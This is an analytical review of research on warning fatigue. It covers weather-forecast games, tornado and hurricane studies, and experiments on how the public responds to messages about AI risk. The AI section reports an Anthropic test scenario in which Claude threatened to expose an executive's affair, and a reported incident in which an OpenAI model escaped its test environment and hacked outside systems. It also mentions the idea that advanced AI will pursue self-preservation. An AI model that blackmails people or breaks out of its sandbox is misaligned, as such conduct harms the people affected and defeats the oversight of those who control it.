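The false alarm ratio, which LeClerc calls the false alarm rate, ranged only from 0.53 to 0.68, whereas the alarms in the chemical plant ranged from nearly always false to nearly always true. The forecasts never gave more than a 51% chance of freezing, so even a very cautious aid would have been wrong about half the time.

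Advice to salt was worth following at every level, because it froze on at least 32% of the nights when the aid gave that advice, and the threshold for salting was a 20% chance of freezing. Advice not to salt was sometimes bad. The aid with the 40% cutoff advised against salting on 45 nights, and it froze on 11 of them (24%), so a student who salted anyway was making the better choice.

### What fewer false alarms achieved

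LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, which is $1,000 for salting and $5,000 times the chance of freezing for not salting. Students rated their trust from 1 to 6. The compliance score compares how often students followed the aid's advice with how often the group without advice made the same choice, so 1.00 means the advice had no influence. The score combines advice to salt with advice not to salt, so it mixes compliance with reliance.

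| Aid advised salting at | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, with probability | Trust, advice only | Trust, with probability | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% or more | $1,050 | $991 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% or more | $1,033 | $994 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
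| 40% or more | $1,042 | $997 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students with the most false alarms trusted the forecasts least, complied less than those at the two middle levels, and made the worst decisions. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), a press release about the article, describes the effect as moderate. Compliance fell again at the 40% cutoff, where the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. LeClerc writes that trust declined there too, but his figures show a decline only among students who did not see the probability.

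Raising the cutoff from 20% to 30%, the kind of change Roulston and Smith had in mind, made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance among students who had only the advice. This is weak evidence against warning less often, because the change lowered the false alarm ratio by only four points. The higher cutoff also made the advice worse, since a student who always followed it would have finished with $5,000 less.

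Only three of the nine groups of students did better on average than they would have by salting every night, which costs $1,000 a night. The group that saw only the temperature averaged $1,084. LeClerc dropped the students who salted every night because he suspected them of playing safe for the minimum prize, but they did better than most of the groups he kept. Dropping them also means the experiment can't show how common extreme responding was.

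### Adding the probability

At the 20% cutoff, showing students the probability as well as the advice saved them about $59 a night. It also raised compliance significantly, while the increase in trust fell just short of significance. Raising the cutoff to 30% saved about $16, which could have been chance. LeClerc concludes that forecasters should state the probability rather than adjust how often they warn.

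The comparison favors the probability because it gives students new information every night, much as a likelihood alarm gives an operator more information than a plain one. A student who sees a 45% chance of freezing has reason to salt whether or not she trusts the aid. Some of the gain from showing the probability may therefore be unrelated to false alarms.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) examined more directly whether stating probabilities protects a forecast's credibility. In its first study, 240 students played 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid the risk of losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 75 tokens for half of them and 25 for the rest. Before each round, students saw the probability of the loss, a recommendation based on it, both, or neither. They knew that the risk averaged 50%, and they earned about $17 each.

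When protection cost 75 tokens, most students without forecasts took the risk, which was the best choice on average. Paying made sense only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. In those rounds, students paid 62% of the time if they had only a recommendation to pay, 88% if they had only the probability, and 82% if they had both. When protection cost 25 tokens, students usually paid, and recommendations were again less effective than probabilities at getting them to switch when the forecast implied they shouldn't pay. But recommendations were better than probabilities at keeping students to the choice they would have made anyway.

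Bolton and Katok then counted the forecasts that had proved wrong for each student so far. They call these false alarms, but the count also includes misses, where a loss struck after the forecast implied taking the risk. Their estimates imply that showing students probabilities weakened the cry-wolf effect without removing it. At a given stage of the game, each additional error cut the estimated odds of following a forecast that called for a change of behavior by about 5% when students saw probabilities, compared with about 9% when they saw only recommendations.

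In a second study, with 118 students at another university, Bolton and Katok explained to some of them how the recommendation was calculated. The explanation softened the cry-wolf effect a little, but people did not follow the recommendation significantly more often. LeClerc had tried a similar explanation in an earlier version of the salting game, and it made no difference. Students in that game followed the aid for an average of three nights before giving up on it.

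Stating probabilities can also lead to worse decisions. In that earlier version, the penalty was $6,000 and the threshold about 17%. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the percentage salted less often than students who saw only the temperature. They seem to have thought a 20% chance was too small to spend money on. When LeClerc gave another group both the percentage and the advice, they made no more errors of this kind than students who saw only the temperature. This matters for severe storms, because the chance that one will hit any particular house is often far below 20% and the potential loss is far greater than the penalty in the game.

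### False alarms compared with missed events

In the salting game, raising the warning cutoff from 20% to 40% spares a student who always follows the warnings 21 false alarms, at $1,000 each. But it also leaves her unprotected on nine more freezing nights, each of which costs her $4,000 more than salting would have, so she ends up $15,000 worse off.

False alarms and missed alarms may also affect later behavior differently. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, studied this with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants played ten seasons online. In each season they had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the climate was extreme, with heatwaves, droughts or floods. A forecast gave the chance of an extreme season and included a warning if that chance was at least 60%.

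Participants then said how much they would pay for full protection. At the end, the computer picked one season to count and drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much bought protection at that price. Under these rules, participants do best by offering exactly what protection is worth to them, which for a risk-neutral participant is 500 points times the chance of an extreme season. The offers show partial losses of confidence that a choice between salting and not salting would not.

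For the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts, one got far too many warnings and one got far too few. In the tenth season all three got accurate forecasts, so any difference between the groups came from the forecasts they had seen earlier. The reliability figures below follow from the experiment's design, and the offers are averages for the tenth season.

| Forecasts in seasons 1–9 | PPV of warnings | NPV when no warning | Offer after a warning | Offer with no warning |
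|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.73 | 0.73 | 330 | 170 |
| Too many warnings | 0.44 | 0.18 | 305 | 170 |
| Too few warnings | 0.18 | 0.44 | 349 | 202 |

People who had received too many warnings offered about 8% less after a warning than people with accurate forecasts, a small cry-wolf effect of 0.2 standard deviations. People who had received too few warnings offered about 19% more when there was no warning and slightly more when there was one.

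That last result surprised the researchers, who had expected misses to make people distrust warnings as well. They suggest that people who had experienced many misses concluded that the forecasts generally understated the risk.

The table shows that the few warnings this group received were the least reliable, with a PPV of 0.18, yet its members offered the most after a warning. They had seen only one or two warnings in nine seasons, which is hardly enough to judge reliability, and disaster had struck without warning in about half of the seasons. Their offers seem to reflect the disasters they remembered more than how accurate the warnings had been. The group with too many warnings had likewise seen only one or two seasons without a warning, so the finding that false alarms did not make people distrust the absence of a warning is also weak.

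False alarms left people with too little protection. After a warning, the average risk was about 73%, which justified offering about 363 points for protection. Everyone offered less, and the group with too many warnings fell furthest short. Misses made people offer more, which moved their offers closer to the right amount after a warning and further from it when there was no warning. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues say that which error does more harm depends on the stakes. When protection is cheap and the damage severe, the caution that follows a miss is less dangerous than the reaction to false alarms, although the miss itself may already have been catastrophic.

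False alarms from the early seasons reduced offers as much as recent ones did, but recent misses reduced them more than early misses did. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the result agrees with LeClerc's earlier salting experiment, in which students who first received inaccurate forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved.

Differences in the stated probability changed offers by up to about 1.1 standard deviations, while a history of faulty forecasts changed them by at most 0.23. People who had experienced many false alarms raised their offers with the stated probability about as steeply as everyone else. People who had experienced many misses responded less to the exact probability after a warning, so they were more likely to overpay when the risk was only moderate.

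A forecaster can also avoid a false alarm by withdrawing the warning before the event, but the change may reduce trust even if the final forecast is right. Losee and Joslyn (2018) gave people successive forecasts of thunderstorms or snow and found that they trusted the forecasts more when these were consistent.

### What the games add and what they leave out

These games resemble a household's situation more closely than the operator experiments do. Players get advice on what to do, protection costs them money they could have kept, and in the salting game a miss costs much more than a false alarm. The cry-wolf effect also appeared after only nine seasons, so it doesn't take the hundreds of alarms an operator hears.

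But a British participant could lose at most £5, which she had just been given. The students in the chemical plant experiment seemed to dread a miss even in an imaginary factory, and people may dread a real flood enough to keep heeding poor warnings. Real protection is also more of a burden than clicking on a salt truck, which would make people less likely to heed them.

The adviser in these games was software whose reputation rested only on the last few rounds. It never explained its mistakes, and no news program discussed them. Participants couldn't look out of the window or call a friend before deciding, whereas the plant students checked doubtful alarms whenever they had time.

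Participants in these games also decided alone. Nautilus reports that in Carnation, the town with the faulty evacuation siren, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and waited for the residents, but nobody came. A resident who hears the siren and sees her neighbors' cars still parked outside has a reason to stay home that the participants did not have.

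## Field data on tornado and hurricane warnings

Outside the laboratory, researchers compare places that have had many false alarms with places that have had few. Most of this work is about tornadoes in the United States, where the National Weather Service records every warning and whether a tornado followed.

A tornado warning covers a stated area for a stated time, and the Weather Service advises most people there to shelter at once. The agency counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in that area during that time. About three in four warnings are false by this measure, a PPV of about 0.25. Nobody officially tells the public afterwards that a warning was false, so residents must judge from what they saw and heard.

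A tornado can kill, and sheltering usually takes less than an hour, so sheltering is justified even when the probability of a tornado is low. Most people therefore ought to obey even an unreliable warning. If they obey less often in areas with more false alarms, those false alarms may be causing deaths.

### Deaths and injuries

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for the effect in tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004. Their regression predicted casualties from the area's recent false alarm ratio, controlling for the tornado's intensity, how often tornadoes occurred there and how far in advance the warning came. If a tornado kills more people in an area with a higher false alarm ratio than a similar tornado does elsewhere, one explanation is that fewer people took shelter.

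Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the increase at 29% to 40%, but doesn't specify how much higher the ratio has to be to produce it.

Areas with many false alarms also differ from other areas in ways that could make tornadoes deadlier. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found that forecasters catch more tornadoes and issue fewer false alarms where radar observes more of the sky in finer detail. People in poorly covered areas therefore get worse warnings as well as more false ones, and either could raise the death toll. Controlling for how early the warning came only partly solves this problem, because a warning based on poor radar data may also be vaguer about where the tornado is.

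Housing is another possible confounder. Most American tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because many people there live in mobile homes. The region also has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which make forecasters worry about issuing too many false alarms. A regression has to separate the effect of false alarms from that of mobile homes.

Simmons thinks the result justifies fewer warnings, and argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that reducing false alarms has merit despite the obvious risk of missing a storm. The Weather Service has moved in that direction since 2012. Its false alarm ratio has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes it warns about and the time people get to prepare.

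### Interviews after 17 storms

Casualties are only indirect evidence of behavior, as Simmons and Sutter acknowledged, so Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done. Between 2008 and 2010 they picked 17 storms. For each one, they called random landline numbers in one affected county and finished within a month of the storm. They completed 804 interviews and compared the answers with each county's average false alarm ratio over three years.

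People in counties with a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher had 18% lower odds of taking some protective action. The odds are the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting, so if half the people would otherwise have acted, an 18% drop leaves about 45%. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were 39% lower. Lacking a family emergency plan was associated with as large a drop in the odds of acting as a ratio about 39 percentage points higher.

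Trainor and colleagues called this the first direct quantitative evidence linking false alarm ratios to protective behavior, and urged significant caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried to interview took part. Two-thirds of respondents were women, and 31% were over 65, an age group that made up 13% of the counties' populations. The regression's fit statistics imply that it used only about 370 of the 804 interviews.

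Everyone interviewed about the same storm shared the same false alarm ratio, so the study compares only 17 places. The storms ranged from false alarms to tornadoes rated EF4, the second-highest damage rating, and the regression did not control for their strength. People have more reason to shelter from a violent tornado than from a storm that produces none. The ratio also included the year of the storm itself. If the storm was a false alarm, it gave residents less reason to shelter and raised the county's ratio, which could produce some of the link between the ratio and sheltering without any loss of trust.

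Trainor and colleagues also asked people to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10. About 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the counties. Once they accounted for other factors, the official ratio didn't predict people's ratings, and the ratings didn't predict what people did. People who trusted their local weather providers reported fewer false alarms.

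The actual ratio predicted behavior, but residents' impression of it did not. They may have learned from experience without being able to estimate the ratio, just as laboratory participants sometimes changed their behavior but not their ratings. Another difference among the 17 storms, such as their strength, could also produce this result even if residents had learned nothing.

### Surveys in the Southeast

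Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link between the actual false alarm ratio and behavior. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys in 12 southeastern states with about 4,000 paid participants, a quarter of whom lived in mobile homes. They asked whether people had acted on a warning about a past tornado, for example by going to a safe place or collecting supplies, and matched the answers to each county's false alarm ratio over the previous five years.

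The average county false alarm ratio was about 87%, but participants estimated it at 39%. As in the telephone interviews, people thought their warnings were much more reliable than they were. The correlation between participants' guesses and the actual ratios in their counties was 0.01.

The next table compares the two projects' findings. Each row shows how the odds of acting changed when the false alarm ratio was ten points higher.

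| Survey | Ratio used | Response | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | actual | any protective action | 18% lower |
| Trainor and colleagues | actual | sheltering instead of doing nothing | 39% lower |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | actual | any physical action | 6% higher (not significant) |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | actual | any physical action | 3% higher (not significant) |
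| Lim and colleagues, all surveys | perceived | any physical action | 8% higher |

The samples were fairly large, which makes it less likely that the nonsignificant result hides a real effect. Allowing for sampling error, the southeastern surveys are compatible with a drop of at most about 6% for each ten-point rise in the actual ratio, and the telephone interviews with a drop of at least about 6%. The two projects therefore agree only if the true effect is near 6%.

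In the last row, people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to say they had acted, which looks like the reverse of a cry-wolf effect. These people may pay more attention to warnings. Someone who goes to the basement and hears no tornado will remember a false alarm, while someone who ignored the warning may not remember it at all. In that case, acting on warnings would lead people to notice false alarms, and the correlation wouldn't show that false alarms encourage action.

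Lim and colleagues also asked why people had not acted, and let them give several reasons. The most common, chosen by 1,341 people, was that the storm didn't seem to be a threat. Past experience, which could include false alarms, led 868 to believe they were not in danger, and 459 doubted that the alert was accurate. Nobody else was taking action, according to 443 people.

When survey participants imagined their reaction to a false alarm, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. But 55% agreed that they would look for more information before deciding, and 44% that they would be more critical. These answers are compatible, because someone can take a warning seriously and still want to check it. But a false alarm probably doesn't make most people more obedient, and the 58% may partly reflect survey participants' tendency to agree with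 the statements they are given.

False alarms seem to leave people feeling better than officials fear. The UCL Warning Research Centre suggests that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it. In the southeastern surveys, embarrassment rose by only about 0.1 on a five-point scale when a warning proved false, while relief rose by 1.6 and gratitude by 1.4. Anger hardly changed. Respondents were recalling or guessing how they feel in general, so the surveys don't show how someone feels at night after a fourth false alarm in a month.

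Lim and colleagues conclude that forecasters should warn when in doubt, though not for every potential tornado. This is nearly the opposite of Simmons's advice.

### Perceived accuracy and trust

In a survey published in 2015, Ripberger and colleagues asked people how accurate they thought tornado warnings were, how much they trusted the Weather Service, and what they would do after a hypothetical warning. People who perceived more false alarms or missed tornadoes trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less willing to act. Ripberger and colleagues also concluded that real errors affect how accurate people think warnings are, whereas the telephone interviews and the southeastern surveys showed almost no connection between the two.

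A survey taken at one time can't show which belief came first. Distrust of government may lead a person both to assume that its warnings are usually wrong and to say she would ignore them. Trainor and colleagues note of their own results that trust and perceived false alarms probably influence each other.

Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 undergraduates in Nebraska. Sawada and colleagues report that a student's odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each percentage point increase in the false alarm ratio the student perceived, or about 10% for ten points. This effect is about as large as the one in the southeastern surveys, but in the opposite direction. Students at one university differ from residents of 12 states, but it is not obvious why they would react to false alarms in the opposite way.

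Other survey findings are also mixed. Lim and colleagues cite work suggesting that frequent false alarms may have slowed residents' response to the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri. They also cite Lindell and colleagues (2016), who found that people with more experience of false alarms were slightly less likely to expect to shelter immediately, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

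### Evacuation orders

The best-known study of false alarms and hurricane evacuation, by Dow and Cutter (1998), examined how residents respond to repeated evacuation orders after storms that missed them. It found no sign of a cry-wolf effect, even though evacuating is far more of a burden than going down to a basement. Families have to pack, drive and find somewhere to stay, perhaps for days. Trainor and colleagues cite the study alongside research on floods and on Colorado's 2002 wildfires that reached similar conclusions.

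When a hurricane misses a town, residents can see on television the damage it does elsewhere, so they know the danger was real. The UCL Warning Research Centre notes that the public can have trouble telling a near miss from a false alarm, and this confusion may help hurricane forecasters. Residents also receive few evacuation orders, perhaps too few to conclude that the next one will be wrong.

The evidence on hurricanes is still thin, partly because officials have little time to study one evacuation before the next. When Hurricane Sandy approached the northeastern United States in 2012, one resident told a reporter she feared that other people would tune out because of earlier false alarms. The Weather Service was worried enough to urge anyone who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution. Such fears don't show how many people stayed home because of an earlier false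 alarm.

In June 2026, Wellington, New Zealand, declared a local emergency and ordered people near the coast to evacuate because forecasters expected powerful swells. Hundreds left, but the flooding and damage were limited, and commentators asked whether the authorities had overreacted and risked "emergency warning fatigue". The forecast of large waves was correct, since one buoy recorded a wave about ten meters high. Whether the warning counts as a false alarm therefore depends on whether it is judged by the waves or by the flooding.

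Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, argue that politics may be a bigger problem than false alarms. When a cyclone threatened New Zealand's North Island in April 2026, one mayor refused to join neighboring councils in declaring an emergency and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves et al. call the result "institutional trust fatigue", in which people judge a warning by what they think of the government. They want officials to publish reviews after each event, explain their decisions, and involve Māori and other community groups in setting the thresholds for action.

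This would probably do little harm, and it resembles the explanations that seem to help after a false alarm. But Eaves and colleagues say research generally finds that people respond no less after false alarms, provided they understand why officials issued the warning. The tornado studies disagree too much to support that much confidence, and nobody has yet reported how Wellington's residents respond to a later order.

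### Bushfires and media stories

Australian officials warn about bushfires repeatedly, but a major disaster happens only once every ten or twenty years, so if people get tired of warnings, it is likely to show there. For *Warning Fatigue*, Mackie (2013) interviewed people in fire-prone areas, used their answers to build a questionnaire, and followed how fatigue changed over the fire season from November 2011 to April 2012.

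She found it difficult to blame fatigue on false alarms alone. Her measure had five parts: trust and credibility, over-warning, false alarms, scepticism, and helplessness. Changes over the season and residents' comments suggested that winter media stories may have worn people out before officials issued their first warnings. If so, people can lose interest without experiencing a false alarm.

Mackie argues that the disaster researchers who called warning fatigue a myth relied mostly on evidence from disasters that develop quickly, and that people may respond differently to a danger they hear about for months. But her questionnaire measured attitudes, so it is weaker evidence about whether residents tired of warnings would leave too late when a fire approached.

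### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure people's experience of false alarms. Until October 2007 the Weather Service warned whole counties, and since then it has warned only the area in a storm's path. Simmons and Sutter's data all come from before the change, when a county's false alarm ratio described the warnings that everyone in the county received. In the later surveys, someone at one end of a county may not have received the false alarms at the other end. This kind of measurement error usually makes a real effect look smaller, which may help explain why Lim and colleagues found no effect.

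Participants' counties also averaged only about 13 warnings in five years, and nearly a third of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. With 13 warnings, a county with a false alarm ratio of 100% and one with a ratio of 85% differ by about two tornadoes, which many residents may never have seen. The study therefore mostly compared unreliable warnings with slightly less reliable ones. In the chemical plant experiment, students who could check their alarms behaved almost identically whether 10% or 30% of the alarms were true, so there may have been little difference in behavior to find between the counties.

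People also disagree about what a false alarm is. Trainor and colleagues asked the people they interviewed to define one and sorted the answers:

| What people took a false alarm to be | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen as predicted | 41% |
| A warning without good cause, such as a mistaken sighting or a lie | 35% |
| Didn't know, or gave an unclear answer | 8.5% |
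| A siren test or a malfunction | 7% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6% |
| No such thing exists | 2% |

Someone in the second row could hear ten warnings without a tornado and report no false alarms, because she thinks the forecasters had good reason to worry each time. This might explain why people estimate a false alarm ratio so far below the official one. Other people would count more false alarms than the Weather Service does. Donner and colleagues, cited by Lim and colleagues, interviewed residents of three southern states and found that they counted any watch, warning or siren without the clear presence of a tornado as a false alarm, which could include warnings that official records count as correct.

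The question about perceived false alarms may not measure what researchers intended. Lim and colleagues also asked people how accurate their tornado alerts were, and the average answer was about 64%, which fits with a perceived false alarm ratio of 39%. But people who gave a high false alarm ratio were no more likely to give a low accuracy figure. Many participants apparently didn't treat the two numbers as opposites, or were guessing.

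The studies also measure different kinds of response. Ripberger and colleagues asked about a hypothetical warning, while Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado, which some participants may have remembered poorly. The telephone interviews asked about a recent storm, but that storm had nearly always produced a tornado. Only 72 of the 804 people were interviewed after one of the two events that the researchers classed as false alarms. A tornado in the last month might make people view the warnings more favorably.

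Finally, people in the field can look for other evidence before they act. Whatever the record of past warnings, they may go to the basement if the sky is black or stay upstairs if it is clear. *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* (2025) reviews evidence that people respond better to evacuation warnings when they see their neighbors leave or hear from family and friends. Past false alarms should matter most when people can't judge the danger from the sky or their neighbors, but none of the tornado surveys examined those cases separately.

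The same review recommends surveys across many countries, because most studies cover a single event, hazard or place. It suggests the World Risk Poll, an international survey, as a possible source of comparable data on trust and response, which would help show whether results from American tornadoes apply elsewhere. To detect a cry-wolf effect, researchers would also need each respondent's history of warnings, and ideally would interview the same households again after the next warning.

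### The size of the effect

PPV probably has a smaller effect in the field than in the simplest laboratory tasks. When students in the chemical plant experiment couldn't check the alarm, raising its PPV from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the share of alarms they answered from about three in ten to nearly all. Suppose 30% of households in one county act on tornado warnings, and the PPV in another county is 0.4 higher. On Trainor and colleagues' estimate, about 49% would act in the second county. If the odds of acting change by only 6% for each 0.1 change in PPV, the value consistent with both sets of surveys, about 36% would act.

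These estimates extrapolate the survey results beyond the range seen in most counties, but they are closer to the modest effects in the weather decision games than to the result of the plant's first experiment. One would expect this, because people can check a warning and have much more to lose than a student participant's bonus.

The casualty figures imply a larger effect. If half the people in a tornado's path shelter, and everyone who dies is in the other half, the share who shelter would have to fall from 50% to 35% for deaths to rise by 30%. By the telephone interviews' estimate for sheltering, a false alarm ratio about 13 points higher would be enough, which is an ordinary difference between southeastern counties. At 6% per ten points, the ratio would have to be nearly 100 points higher. Either the southeastern surveys missed much of the effect, or something other than false alarms,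 such as poor radar coverage, probably explains most of the extra deaths that Simmons and Sutter found.

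## Survey experiments on AI risk messages and failed warnings

Tornado researchers have to study whatever warnings a county happened to receive, but survey researchers can write the warnings and randomly assign who reads which one. They can vary a warning's content, who gives it, or what readers learn about earlier warnings from the same source. Only the last of these would test for a cry-wolf effect, and nearly all the experiments on AI risk vary the content.

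### Extinction headlines and present harms

A warning can weaken other warnings even if it doesn't prove false. Critics of talk about human extinction argue that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

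Participants read five headlines with short introductions that, depending on their group, presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, a cause of present harms or a source of benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in the content they read. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

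The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of hypotheses, because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69, and three or four of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
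| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms comes from May, when people who had read about extinction expected those harms to matter less, by 0.42. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June found a small difference in the opposite direction. People still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

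Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time, so a committee hearing on extinction can take the place of one on deepfakes. The experiments are therefore good evidence that extinction headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but weaker evidence about which problems governments take up.

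In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI risk would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages from a set of 18, three on each of six themes, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

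Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The survey didn't test these explanations. It also didn't measure whether any message changed people's beliefs, so its ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results. A headline about extinction can raise concern about extinction and still seem less compelling than one about losing a job.

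The ranking may also depend on the wording of a few sentences. The mental health and existential risk themes had only three messages each, and one unusual message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average. However, the researchers say that extinction warnings moved them to act, so they had no obvious motive to find such warnings weak.

### Readers who saw real misalignment findings

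The headlines and slogans in these studies were general claims about AI, but Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave some readers an actual misalignment demonstration. They mainly tested whether people see AI differently when writers describe it in human terms, for example as "thinking". They analyzed the answers of 815 Americans, none with a degree in computer science or a related field, who filled in surveys before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

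For comparison, 97 of these people read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In the report's simulated scenario, Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to his wife and superiors.

Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. The correct answer to one question was that Anthropic's experiments were artificial simulations, so most of the remaining readers probably knew that the blackmail was staged.

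The packet still changed their views. They judged AI's effect on society much more negatively after reading it than when asked the same question before. The Bayes factor for this shift was about 147,000, meaning that the answers were that many times as likely if opinions had shifted as if they hadn't. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). That result is harder to interpret because the questions about testing were different before and after, and the later ones may have been harder to answer optimistically.

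The questions about losing control of AI show how much this can matter. Before reading, people said whether they agreed, for instance, that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they were asked about a much bolder claim, that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell in all five groups, by 0.14 points among people who had read the warnings and by 0.29 to 0.75 points among people who had read one of the four neutral packets.

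Hou and colleagues looked only at the change within the Doomsday group and found it inconclusive. But comparison with the other groups shows that the Doomsday texts left readers more worried about losing control than a neutral text would have. Everyone in the group read all three texts, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of this effect came from the Anthropic report.

Human-sounding language made little or no difference in the four neutral packets. If the same holds for misalignment demonstrations, drier wording would do little to make them less alarming. But the researchers edited ordinary explanations of AI, which gave readers little to be alarmed about in either version.

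Hou and colleagues left out people with technical training, who may react differently to such texts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts about their objections to AI safety and reactions to its arguments. The experts fell into two camps, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

Although 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Many experts may therefore have formed their views without knowing some of the main arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk about existential risk before and after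 the event. People who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually open to its message, so changes in their views are a poor guide to how the general public would react.

### An incident in place of a prediction

All of these texts warned about something that hadn't happened outside a test. In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested a script about a real event. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened.

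The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident, and reports that this had a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

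This is suggestive, but Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random and gives no figures. The August script also differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made some skeptics more receptive. Because an event replaced the testimony of three executives, the comparison can't separate distrust of the executives from a general preference for events over predictions.

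The incident also differs somewhat from a true alarm after a run of false ones, because participants mostly learned of the danger and its first real example in the same session. If they had remembered earlier warnings and then seen one come true, they would have had reason to trust the people who gave them. Learning of both at once could raise their estimate of the base rate of such events without changing their view of anyone's record.

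The July groups supported the proposed safety rules, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting by companies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Theory would predict this if people thought the rules had few drawbacks or were useful for other reasons, because someone with a low response threshold can act on a warning even if she thinks the danger is improbable.

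None of the controlled experiments above randomized the source of a warning. Hoes and Gilardi removed differences in style between news outlets, and everyone in Hou and colleagues' Doomsday group read the same three texts. These experiments therefore can't show whether people would take the same finding more seriously from a university than from the company that built the model.

### How long the effects last

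Hou and colleagues measured opinions within a single session, and Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up. Evidence from other topics suggests that much of the effect would fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI shifted people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards but only 1.9 points at a later follow-up. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

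If the effect of the extinction headlines faded at the same rate as the effect of conversations with the AI, the quarter-point rise would shrink to about 0.04 points. This is only illustrative, because reading five headlines differs from having a conversation, and people may see AI warnings repeatedly.

Forgetting could also limit a cry-wolf effect. Breznitz thought that false alarms do harm only because people remember them. People who follow AI closely, such as journalists and policy staff, are more likely to remember who predicted what, so a loss of credibility might appear among them long before it appeared in a survey of the general public.

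### Why people hesitate to warn

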